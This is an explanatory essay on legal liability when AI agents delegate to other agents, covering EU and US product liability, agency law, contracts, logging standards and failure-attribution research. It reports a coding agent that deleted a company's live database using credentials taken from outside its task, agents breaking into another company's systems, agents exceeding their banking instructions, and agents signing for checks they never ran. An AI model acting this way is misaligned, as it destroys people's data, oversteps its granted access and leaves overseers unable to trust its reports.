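The Directive applies to products that enter the market or commercial use after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction published in May 2026 changed the date to include products released on 9 December. Products released earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The release date may be hard to determine for software that changes every month. Under the recitals, a substantial modification through an update, or through an AI system's continuous learning, counts as a new release. If X launched A as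 a scheduling assistant in the summer of 2026 and in 2027 gave it the ability to answer questions about doses, the new rules would probably apply to the later version.

The Directive also needs national laws to put it into effect, and many countries are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. The Austrian parliament's website still showed no government bill on 4 December.

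The delay matters to victims because a directive binds governments and does not by itself let one private party sue another. Courts should interpret existing national law to fit the Directive as far as they can, but a patient in a country that has not yet written it into national law may first have to argue that A is a product.

### Parts chosen while the agent is running

Srinivasan argues that the law on components assumes parts are fixed in advance. If that is right, a court would first have to decide whether X is the "assembler" of a product whose parts it never specified.

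The objection is weaker against the duty in *MacPherson* than it first seems. Buick had to test the wheel before it sold the car because that was its last chance. X cannot test B in advance, but it can build A to test each answer that B returns. The test then runs on the carer's phone instead of in the factory, and for a dose it is still an ordinary and simple test.

American courts have also considered parts added after a sale. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), several companies had sold the US Navy pumps and turbines that needed asbestos to work, and the Navy added the asbestos later. The Supreme Court held that the makers could still have a duty to warn. The duty applies if the product requires the added part, the maker has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and the maker has no reason to think users will realise the danger. This rule covers only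 maritime cases, and California's Supreme Court took a narrower view of similar equipment in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012). *DeVries* is still a useful comparison because A requires some source of medication records and the carer cannot see that a source is unreliable. But it requires only a warning, which would help a busy carer much less than a dose check.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer's liability for a defective component depends on whether the component is within the "manufacturer's control". It is if the manufacturer integrates, connects or supplies the component, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. The recitals give the example of a television whose maker presents it as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company's website. The television maker is liable for defects in that app. A manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection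 technically possible, recommending certain brands, or failing to forbid a component.

How these words apply depends on how A came to use B.

| How A came to use B | Is B within X's control? |
|---|---|
| X built A to call B | Yes, because X made the connection |
| X put B on a list of approved agents, and A picked it | Very likely, because X authorised the connection |
| A searched public agent cards and picked B | Uncertain |
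| The home-care firm added B in A's settings | Probably not, because X only made the connection possible |

The dosage example is the uncertain case. X can argue that it only made A capable of talking to other agents, as a television maker builds a set that can run apps, and that it never consented to B. The patient can answer that a viewer chooses which app to install, while nobody outside X helped choose B. X wrote the software that found B, selected it and connected to it, so X "performed" the connection through its product. The patient has the better argument, particularly if X sells A as an assistant that can answer questions about medication. But the wording is not decisive, and the drafters seem to have had televisions and smart fridges in mind.

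The answer often won't matter to the injured patient. Even if B is outside X's control, A is probably defective because X foresaw connections to other agents and built no check on the doses they return. The patient can also bring claims against Y and Z directly, because the recitals allow a claim against the maker of a component that is itself a product, even if its integration was outside the main manufacturer's control.

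Whether B and C count as components within X's control matters much more when no sensible check would have caught the error. Suppose C returns 5 milligrams for a patient whose record lists 4, and both are normal doses of the drug. A's arithmetic check passes the answer, and there may be nothing wrong with A itself. X is then liable only if B and C count as components within its control. If Z is bankrupt and B passed on the figure unchanged, whether the patient gets any compensation under the Directive depends on that classification.

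The wording also gives an advantage to less careful companies. If X tests and approves ten records agents, it has clearly authorised those connections and is liable for their defects, but if it lets A pick from the whole internet, it can at least argue that it authorised none of them. One of Srinivasan's proposals would remove this advantage by having lawmakers presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility unless the developer proves otherwise.

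### The overdose and the surplus order

In an American court, the injured patient has a good negligence claim against X. The danger was foreseeable, X knew that carers would rely on A's answers, and a cheap test would have caught the error. A strict liability claim could succeed only if the court accepted A as a product. The patient would usually also have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and could point to the same dose check. Z could be liable because C was itself defective, but only if the court treats C as a product and its wrong unit as more than bad information. Y can argue that B only repeated what it received, but leaving the source of a medical dose out of a summary is a questionable design choice.

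Under the Directive, X is liable even if it was careful, because A lacks the safety that people can expect from a medication assistant. Z is liable for C's wrong unit whether C counts as a component of B or as a separate product. Y's position is less certain. It would be responsible for C if B's choice of C falls within Y's control, by the same argument that could make X responsible for B.

In the variant with the bare number, Z is probably not liable in Europe or America, because B supplied the wrong unit. Y would have difficulty defending B's design as safe, even if B handles its usual sources correctly, because B chose an unfamiliar source and guessed the unit of a strong painkiller. X remains liable in Europe, and probably in America, because A lacked a check regardless of where the unit came from.

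The patient with the surplus medicine has a much weaker claim, because the order injured nobody and damaged no property. In America, the "economic loss rule" generally excludes purely financial losses from product liability and leaves them to contract law. The Directive excludes them too, but it allows other claims under national law, so the result may depend on where the patient lives. French courts are much more willing than German courts to allow claims for carelessness that causes only financial loss.

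Many agents make bookings, purchases and payments and file documents, and their mistakes will often cost someone money without physically injuring anyone. Neither system of product liability offers much to the victims of such mistakes.

### Agreements between suppliers

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, tool, service or component used in it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its duties under the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models. The article does not determine who compensates a victim, but a provider with such an agreement would know who its suppliers are and what information they have promised to provide.

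This duty does not apply yet. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an amending package, the AI omnibus, delayed a core part of the Act. The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

If A is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, it will probably be a high-risk system. X would then need a written agreement with Y before A used B, and A could not sign one while the carer waited. X could comply most simply by letting A use only agents whose makers had already signed. A's suppliers would then be known and there would be time to examine them, roughly as with Buick. If X ignored the rule, the patient might also argue that X had broken a mandatory safety requirement, and ask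 the court to presume that A was defective. It is unclear whether a court would accept a missing agreement as the right kind of breach.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. The directive would have made claims easier to prove but created no new right to compensation, so it would have helped the patient with the surplus medicine only where national law already allowed a claim for financial loss. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

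When the European Parliament debated AI on 22 October 2026, the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to bring back liability rules. Stanciuc reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal of the rules "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would expect the manufacturer to pay, and asked for a law that also covers development and testing. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

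The centre-right is not entirely united. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, names Axel Voss, from the same political group as Kokalari, among the members who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

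Both sides' arguments have a weakness. The phone charger is a poor example of a gap in the law, because the new product liability rules already treat a defective AI system that injures someone much like a defective charger. The AI Act imposes safety duties and fines but gives victims no general right to compensation.

The case for new rules is stronger for losses that product liability does not cover. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Hugging Face could not use the new Directive to recover its losses, because only natural persons can claim under it. A developer whose agents do harm during internal testing may also be able to argue that it had not yet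 put the product on the market.

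## When the delegator answers for its delegates

Whereas product liability law starts from a defective product, agency law starts from delegation, in which one party (the principal) asks another (the agent) to act on its behalf. It determines when the agent's acts bind the principal and when the principal has to pay for the agent's mistakes. Because it covers contracts as well as injuries, it may also help the patient with the surplus medicine.

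### Subagents and careless choices

Suppose A, B and C are people. The home-care firm appoints A to advise its carers, A asks B for a patient's records, and B asks C for the dose.

A can bind the firm only within A's authority. Actual authority covers whatever A reasonably believes the firm wants, judging by what the firm has said and done. Apparent authority covers what the firm's conduct leads outsiders to reasonably believe A may do. If A has ordered medicine from one pharmacy for a year on the firm's order forms, the pharmacy can usually hold the firm to the next order, even if the firm has privately told A to stop.

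Section 3.15 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of this area of law, covers agents who delegate. If agent A appoints B to do part of a job that A took on for a firm, B is a subagent, and A is responsible to the firm for what B does. A needs actual or apparent authority from the firm to appoint B, and B owes duties to both A and the firm. But if A only recommends B and the firm itself hires B, A and B are fellow agents, and A is not normally responsible for B's mistakes.

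The patient is not part of any of these arrangements but can rely on other rules. Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. This liability does not usually extend to independent contractors. Gabison and Xian explain that courts distinguish employees from contractors by the contract and how much control the principal exercised. A principal can also be liable for its own carelessness, either in choosing an agent without reasonable inquiries (negligent selection) or in failing to monitor or control the agent afterwards (negligent supervision).

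### Why software does not quite fit

Agency requires both sides to agree, and a program can't agree to anything. The Restatement's commentary treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. Gabison and Xian also think that current AI agents cannot form a true agency relationship, and note that many scholars therefore prefer strict product liability. But Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, and suggest that negligence combined with vicarious liability may suit such agents better.

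Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee committed, but software cannot commit a wrong, because only a person can be negligent. A court could get round this by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been negligent. A human records clerk who passed on the dose of a strong painkiller without saying where the figure came from probably would have been. But judging software this way would be new for most courts.

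Claims of negligent selection or supervision avoid the problem because they concern the principal's own conduct. Gabison and Xian treat a human's choice of the first AI agent as a matter of selection, and say that when that agent picks others, any failure is more likely to be one of supervision. The home-care firm might therefore be liable for negligent selection if nobody there asked X whether A checks doses.

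Supervising A's choice of B is harder, because A chooses in a second while a carer waits, so the supervision has to happen beforehand, through settings such as a list of approved agents. The settings should also limit what information A can share. The firm may have authorised A to find out a dose but not to send a patient's details to a stranger, and Gabison and Xian doubt that an AI agent can recognise such limits without clear instructions.

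It is also unclear whose agent A is. Gabison and Xian assume that a principal has enough control over the agent to be vicariously liable, but in the dosage example two companies share control. The firm decides what its carers use A for, while X decides how A picks other agents and can change that overnight with an update. X is therefore better placed to supervise A's choices, although the firm can always stop using A.

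### Answering for each other by contract

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues try to recreate these responsibilities for AI agents that hire one another in an open market. They propose a design and do not test it. In a chain where A delegates to B and B delegates to C, it would work like this:

1. A splits the task until somebody can verify the result of each part. Tomašev and colleagues call this "contract-first decomposition".
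2. A and B agree on what B must deliver, how A will check it, how B will report progress, and what the penalties are. They put this into a smart contract, a program that holds the payment and releases it when the agreed conditions are met.
3. B delegates part of the work to C under a separate contract, checks C's result and obtains signed proof from C.
4. B finishes its own part and sends A the result, along with the signed statements from the rest of the chain.
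5. A checks B's own work. It then uses the signed statements to check that B verified C's work properly.
6. If A is satisfied, it releases the payment and gives B a signed receipt, which becomes part of B's public record.

A monitors B's ability to monitor C rather than monitoring C directly, because A and C have no contract and B may want to keep its supplier secret. An independent body can certify that B's methods are good enough.

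Claims follow the same route. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B under their contract, and B claims from C under theirs. B cannot avoid liability by blaming its subcontractor. This is close to section 3.15, except that a human subagent also owes duties to the original principal, whereas Tomašev and colleagues give A no claim against C.

The design depends on someone being able to verify the work. Tomašev and colleagues list four ways to do this: inspect the result, pay an outside auditor, require a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, or ask several agents and reward those that agree with the majority. A cryptographic proof would not catch a wrong dose if C's program itself writes the wrong unit, and a majority of agents could make the same mistake. That leaves the dose check. The contracts give A a reason to run it, but A or an auditor still has to do so.

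Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, routine tasks may not justify the overhead of these measures. They also worry that agents competing on price will skip expensive checks, leaving poorer users with the unchecked service. They therefore want checks to be compulsory for some kinds of work, including handling health data.

### Where the contracts run out

Suppose X pays the patient 100,000 euros. Y has promised to cover X for losses caused by B's answers, and Z has promised Y the same for C's. If everyone is solvent, Z bears the loss. If Z is bankrupt, the loss stays with Y. But if Y is bankrupt, X is left with the loss, even though Z made the mistake and may be able to pay, because X has no contract with Z. To recover the money from Z, X would have to use the right of recourse in liability law and show that Z was also liable to the patient.

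Real contracts are rarely so generous. Software terms often limit the supplier's liability to what the customer paid over the past year. If X paid Y 2 cents for each of 50,000 answers, it could recover 1,000 euros and would bear the other 99,000. Gabison and Xian explain that AI providers are reluctant to accept risks they cannot quantify because they do not know how customers will use their agents. They think that contracts should divide the risk, but that courts and legislators first need to clarify who is liable without a contract.

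X may not know which terms it has accepted. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms. A might therefore accept Y's limit on liability on X's behalf while looking up a dose. If B's agent card gives an address for requests but no company name, X may be unable to tell which company to enforce the contract against.

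Tomašev and colleagues propose a remedy for suppliers that are missing or bankrupt. B puts up a bond before starting work, and can lose it if A challenges the result within an agreed period. A must put up a matching bond to do so, and a panel of human experts or AI agents settles any dispute that software cannot settle.

A bond works well for small losses. To cover the overdose, Y would have to set aside 100,000 euros for every answer. If the challenge period is 30 days and capital costs Y 6 per cent a year, each answer would cost Y about 490 euros, compared with the expected harm of 10 euros calculated earlier. Y could use one bond for all its answers, but it would cover only one overdose, and a fault in C's units could injure many patients in the same week. Insurance makes more sense for losses of this size, as Tomašev and colleagues also suggest.

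Once the challenge period is over, the only penalty for a newly discovered error is damage to B's reputation. That may be enough to deter a company that values its reputation, but it is a weak threat to an anonymous operator, who can register the same agent again under another name.

The contracts also don't directly help the patient, who is not a party to any of them. An injured patient can sue X, Y or Z for negligence or under product liability law, even though A has no contractual claim against C. The contracts then determine which company bears the cost. The patient with the surplus medicine usually does need a contract to sue, and may have one only with the home-care firm.

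The most serious weakness is that an agent can sign for work it hasn't really checked, because everything in the design depends on those signatures. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a report in which B scores C's work at 0.87 for quality. B benefits from a good score, which makes A more likely to accept the result and pay. B could check only that C's answer has the right format, sign it, and still truthfully say it ran a check. Certification helps only if the certifier tests more than B's paperwork, for instance by sending B answers with wrong units and counting how many it signs.

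### Liability firebreaks

Nobody can reasonably expect a carer to audit an agent five hand-offs away. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for such chains, points set by contract at which an agent has to do one of two things:

- It accepts full liability for everything its sub-agents do, which in effect insures the user against their failures.
- It stops and asks the human principal for renewed authority.

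In practice, the company behind the agent accepts the liability. Suppose there is a firebreak just before A contacts B. If X accepts liability for B and C, the home-care firm knows who will pay and no longer needs to find out who Y and Z are. The firm still depends on X being solvent or insured. X would probably let A use only agents whose makers it knows.

If X does not accept liability, A has to stop and ask. It might show the carer a message with a button to continue, saying that it needs to use an outside records service X has not examined. She has six more visits that evening and no way to judge Y, so she will probably press the button. If the patient is then injured, X can point out that a human approved the step.

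Asking the carer also mistakes the user for the principal. The firm put A to work, so the request should go to someone there who knows enough to judge it and has the authority to refuse. If nobody is available in the evening, A should tell the carer to ring a pharmacist. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks, and giving a patient a strong painkiller cannot be undone.

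### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like the carer's a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had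 been looking at her phone. But her job was to watch a car that almost always drove itself, and people are known to be bad at that.

Tomašev and colleagues cite Elish and warn against adding people to delegation chains merely to absorb liability. They suggest making approval more demanding when a decision is risky or uncertain, for example by asking for a written reason. They also recognise that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking.

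A more demanding approval screen would not be enough for the carer. Even if she had to write a reason, she could not base it on C's original answer or Y's record, because she cannot see either. It is fair to count a person's approval against them only if they could have found the error in the time they had and could have refused without being penalised. The carer might meet these conditions if A showed her the dose in milligrams next to the normal range, because she could then see the problem for herself.

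### What AB 316 leaves open

Companies could also try to blame the software. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

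The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), discusses this case and reports no example of such a defence succeeding. The law firm Baker Botts thinks the statute only makes explicit what courts would probably have decided anyway. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who authored the bill, calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

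The statute is narrower than its supporters' language may suggest. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The version the California Senate Judiciary Committee examined in June 2025 contained only the ban on the defence. The final text, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, adds that defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. Victims must still prove every part of their case.

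If the dosage example took place in California, X could not argue in its defense that A chose B on its own. It could still argue that Y and Z were more to blame, or that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. The last argument would be weak for a confusion of units, but might work for a more unusual failure.

X might also argue that B, as another company's AI, acted autonomously. But the ban covers AI that the defendant "developed, modified, or used", and X arguably used B when A sent it a question. If a court accepted that X used B, X would have to show that Y itself was at fault, so the dispute would at least be between companies that can pay.

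Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took a similar position in September 2026. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports his view that a business remains responsible when an agent it uses causes trouble. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Ferguson criticised human-sounding language about agents as a way to shield companies. Ferguson compared an agent to a tool, arguing that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

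The comparison is convincing when an agent follows instructions. It is less helpful when the agent does something nobody told it to do, which is when companies are most likely to blame the software. It also doesn't determine which company was using the tool. Ferguson's record suggests some sympathy for developers. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, arguing that other people would be the ones using it to deceive.

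Ferguson's remarks state enforcement policy and do not create a right to compensation. He sees no need for new laws yet, but some existing laws may be hard to apply because they depend on what a person intended. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. The main federal statute covers only people who "intentionally access" a computer, and a company whose agent breaks into one may not have intended the break-in.

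### Customers who share their passwords

Banks face the opposite situation, in which the customer is the delegator. Some people give an AI agent their bank login details so that it can pay bills or move money. Mills (2026) reports in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and other banks are trying to contain the risk. JPMorgan has blocked some services that customers use to share their login details, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Some agents appear to have exceeded their instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify this.

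24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026) reports that Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, warned customers in a post on 13 October 2026 that responsibility for misuse "could shift" to them. His wording is more cautious than ActuIA's report that the bank leaves such losses with the customer.

American law already gives the warning some support. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, to as little as 50 dollars if they report a lost card quickly. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Under the official commentary, this holds even if the person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeded their authority.

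If a court treats the company that runs an agent like the family member, the customer bears the loss when the agent pays too much. In an American version of the reordering case, a patient who had given A a bank login probably could not recover the price of the surplus medicine from the bank. That seems reasonable between the patient and the bank, because the bank had no way to tell that the order was twenty times too large. The patient may still have a claim against X.

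It is much less clear what happens if an attacker uses a prompt injection to make the agent send them money. The customer gave access to the agent's operator, not to the attacker. The bank cannot settle the question through its contract terms, because federal law bars it from making consumers liable for more than Regulation E allows.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database from the servers of Railway, a cloud host. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway gave Railway's version a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails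 fix that*.

The two accounts agree on the main events. The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of its system, when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, using an access token from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full access to the company's Railway account. The volume held the live data, and Railway's system deleted it at once, along with the backups that PocketOS could see. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

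On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway, which kept separate disaster backups, had recovered the data. The recovery took about 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

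Each company could have prevented or limited the harm.

| Company | Role | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Customer | Kept the token where the agent could not read it, and kept a recent backup with another provider |
| Cursor | Coding tool | Blocked the deletion command or required a person to approve it |
| Anthropic | Model developer | Trained the model not to use login details from outside its task |
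| Railway | Cloud host | Delayed the deletion, limited what the token could do, and found the disaster backups sooner |

Railway had the easiest fix. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the interface the agent used did not. Railway extended the delay to that interface within days. The delay works whichever agent, model or token is involved, and does not depend on anyone's judgement at the time.

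The companies disagree about how narrowly the token could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but admits that the process did not make the right choice obvious. PocketOS needed a token that could only change web domains. If those domains belonged to the live system, even a token limited to that system could still have deleted its volume.

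Cursor's part is harder to judge. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems, and the agent's request was such a command. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and reports that neither replied. Crane left Anthropic's responsibility for a later post.

The agent's "confession" is weaker evidence than Crane suggests. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, but a language model can write a plausible explanation without an accurate record of its reasons. Futurism also warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. One of the rules the agent quoted banned destructive commands in git, a program for managing code. Deleting a volume is far worse, but that rule did not literally cover it. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that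 the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits.

Under the rules for human agents, PocketOS would find it hard to avoid responsibility. An employee who destroyed records while trying to fix a fault would still be acting in the course of their work, so the employer would answer to its customers for the damage. Although the agent had no actual authority to delete live data, Railway received a valid token, and a company that gives someone its credentials usually bears the risk of how they use them. PocketOS's best defense is that Railway knew how powerful the token was, while PocketOS did not.

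Crane writes that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative". If a rental firm sued PocketOS in California, AB 316 would prevent PocketOS from using that as a defence, though it could still present evidence that Cursor and Railway were at fault. Railway had not developed, modified or used the agent, so it could use a version of the same defence, based on Cooper's description of the agent as a "rogue customer AI". Railway would in effect be blaming PocketOS for giving the agent access to the token.

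At first, most of the loss fell on PocketOS and the rental firms, which spent a weekend doing emergency work by hand. Railway paid for the recovery and the changes to its system. Crane had contacted lawyers before the data was restored, but neither Railway's account nor Cooper's statement to ABC News mentions compensation.

If the data had been lost permanently, the rental firms could have claimed from PocketOS under their contracts, and PocketOS could have claimed from Cursor and Railway under its own. The amounts recovered would have depended on the limits in those contracts. The rental firms would have had difficulty claiming from anyone except PocketOS, the smallest company in the chain, because they had no contract with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway and their loss was purely financial.

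## Finding out which agent caused the harm

PocketOS and Railway disagreed about who was at fault, but they agreed on which agent had deleted the data. In the dosage example, the parties can't argue about fault until they know whether C returned the wrong unit or returned a number without a unit, to which B added the wrong one. In Europe, the injured patient may not need to know this to claim from X, but X needs to know it to recover the money from Y or Z. Every claim based on fault requires a finding of fact like this.

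### What a log needs to record

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every hand-off between agents. It would show which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. For the overdose, the records might look like this:

| Agent or tool | Built by | What it received | What it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Z | B's request for the patient's evening dose | "5 ml" |
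| B | Y | A's question, then "5 ml" from C | "evening dose: 5 ml" |
| A | X | The carer's question, then B's line | "evening dose: 5 ml" |

In the variant where C returns only the number 5, B's output is the same, so a log of B's outputs alone would be identical in both cases. A log that also included B's inputs would show "5" going in and "5 ml" coming out. B's instructions matter too, because if A had asked B to give every dose in millilitres, X would have to explain that request.

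Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much the missing inputs matter. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had another agent search the records for the step that caused each failure. It found the right step in 17 per cent of cases when it could see only the outputs, and in 30 per cent when it could also see the inputs and how each system was set up. Chen and colleagues captured the messages with software placed between the agents and their language models. This is better than asking an agent what it did, because an agent's explanation can be as unreliable as the "confession" in the PocketOS case.

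### Standards for identity and tracing

A record of what B did won't help the patient much if nobody can connect B to Y. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and made agent identity a research priority. It has also published a concept paper on adapting existing identity standards to agents, but this is far from a finished standard. When Srinivasan described this work in mid-2026, no law required companies to use such standards.

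Standards for the logs are further along. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, divides a run into "spans", one for each operation, such as a tool call. Each span carries an identifier for the whole run and another for the operation that started it, so a developer can view the run as a tree. Developers already debug agents with tools built on OpenTelemetry, according to *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The OpenTelemetry project has also published conventions for recording agents' actions. If A, B and C all passed on the same run identifier, somebody could later join the logs of X, Y and Z, but all three companies would have to support this and agree to hand over their logs.

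A log can also follow the standard and still lack the evidence needed to find where a mistake began. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, created 216 runs in which one component chose the wrong record to update. Several steps later, another component updated that record without any error message, and only a final check revealed the problem. Zhu and Pu then asked five language models to find the step where the mistake began. With the full log, the models found the right step in 33.8 to 97.2 per cent of runs. When the log contained only fields with a direct equivalent in OpenTelemetry's general conventions, the models still noticed almost every failure but found its origin at most 0.5 per cent of the time.

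Companies can still use OpenTelemetry and add more detail to their logs. But a company that records only the basic fields might learn that something went wrong with a dose and be unable to find out where.

### Looking for the decisive error

Failure attribution means identifying which agent caused a chain to fail, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that much of the research uses. An agent's mistake in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded had the mistake been replaced with the correct action and the later steps changed accordingly. If there are several decisive errors, the earliest one counts. In the dosage example, that error is C's "5 ml".

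Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could find the agent and the step responsible for a failure. They used Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 systems of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The models were given each log all at once or one step at a time, or were repeatedly asked which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for finding the agent and only 14.2 per cent for finding the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

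Newer methods do much better on the same runs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called EMFA. It starts from the final failure and traces the information that led to it, marking where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where they corrected it. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces a shortlist of at most four steps, and a language model judges which of these, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

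The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the two parts of Who&When. One part has 58 runs from a single hand-designed system, and the other has 126 runs from systems that an algorithm assembled. CHIEF is an earlier method that maps how the steps depend on each other.

| Method | Agent, hand-designed | Step, hand-designed | Agent, assembled | Step, assembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
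| Whole log at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

The improvement over reading the whole log at once is large. EMFA's lead over CHIEF is much less certain, since it is only two runs on the hand-designed system. EMFA also only predicts what would have happened after a correction, without testing the prediction. When Chen and colleagues let an agent rerun parts of the failed task to check its hypotheses, its accuracy on their own test rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, a small gain for the extra work.

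### Planted errors are easier to find

Because labelling real failures takes so long, researchers also make failures with a known cause. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 of them. To build it, researchers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026).

The best scores come from tests like this. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained and tested three methods on the text runs of Who&When Pro and on the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method found the right step.

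| Method | Planted errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| RecordRoute | 88.5 | 27.1 |
| ASCon | 77.1 | 18.8 |
| StepFinder | 73.3 | 11.0 |

This drop occurred partly because the runs with planted errors had fewer steps to choose from (about 6 on average, compared with 27 for the natural failures), and there were far more of them to learn from (6,257 compared with 218).

Planted errors can leave traces that real errors do not. For *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) wrote a simple program that scores the words of each step separately, so it cannot notice when one step contradicts another. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs from one system in Who&When Pro, and in 95.2 per cent of the 3,276 runs from another. In the first system, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped right after the planted error. Language models trained on those runs scored almost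 100 per cent, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1, which was not trained on them, started at 58.8 per cent and lost only about 4 points.

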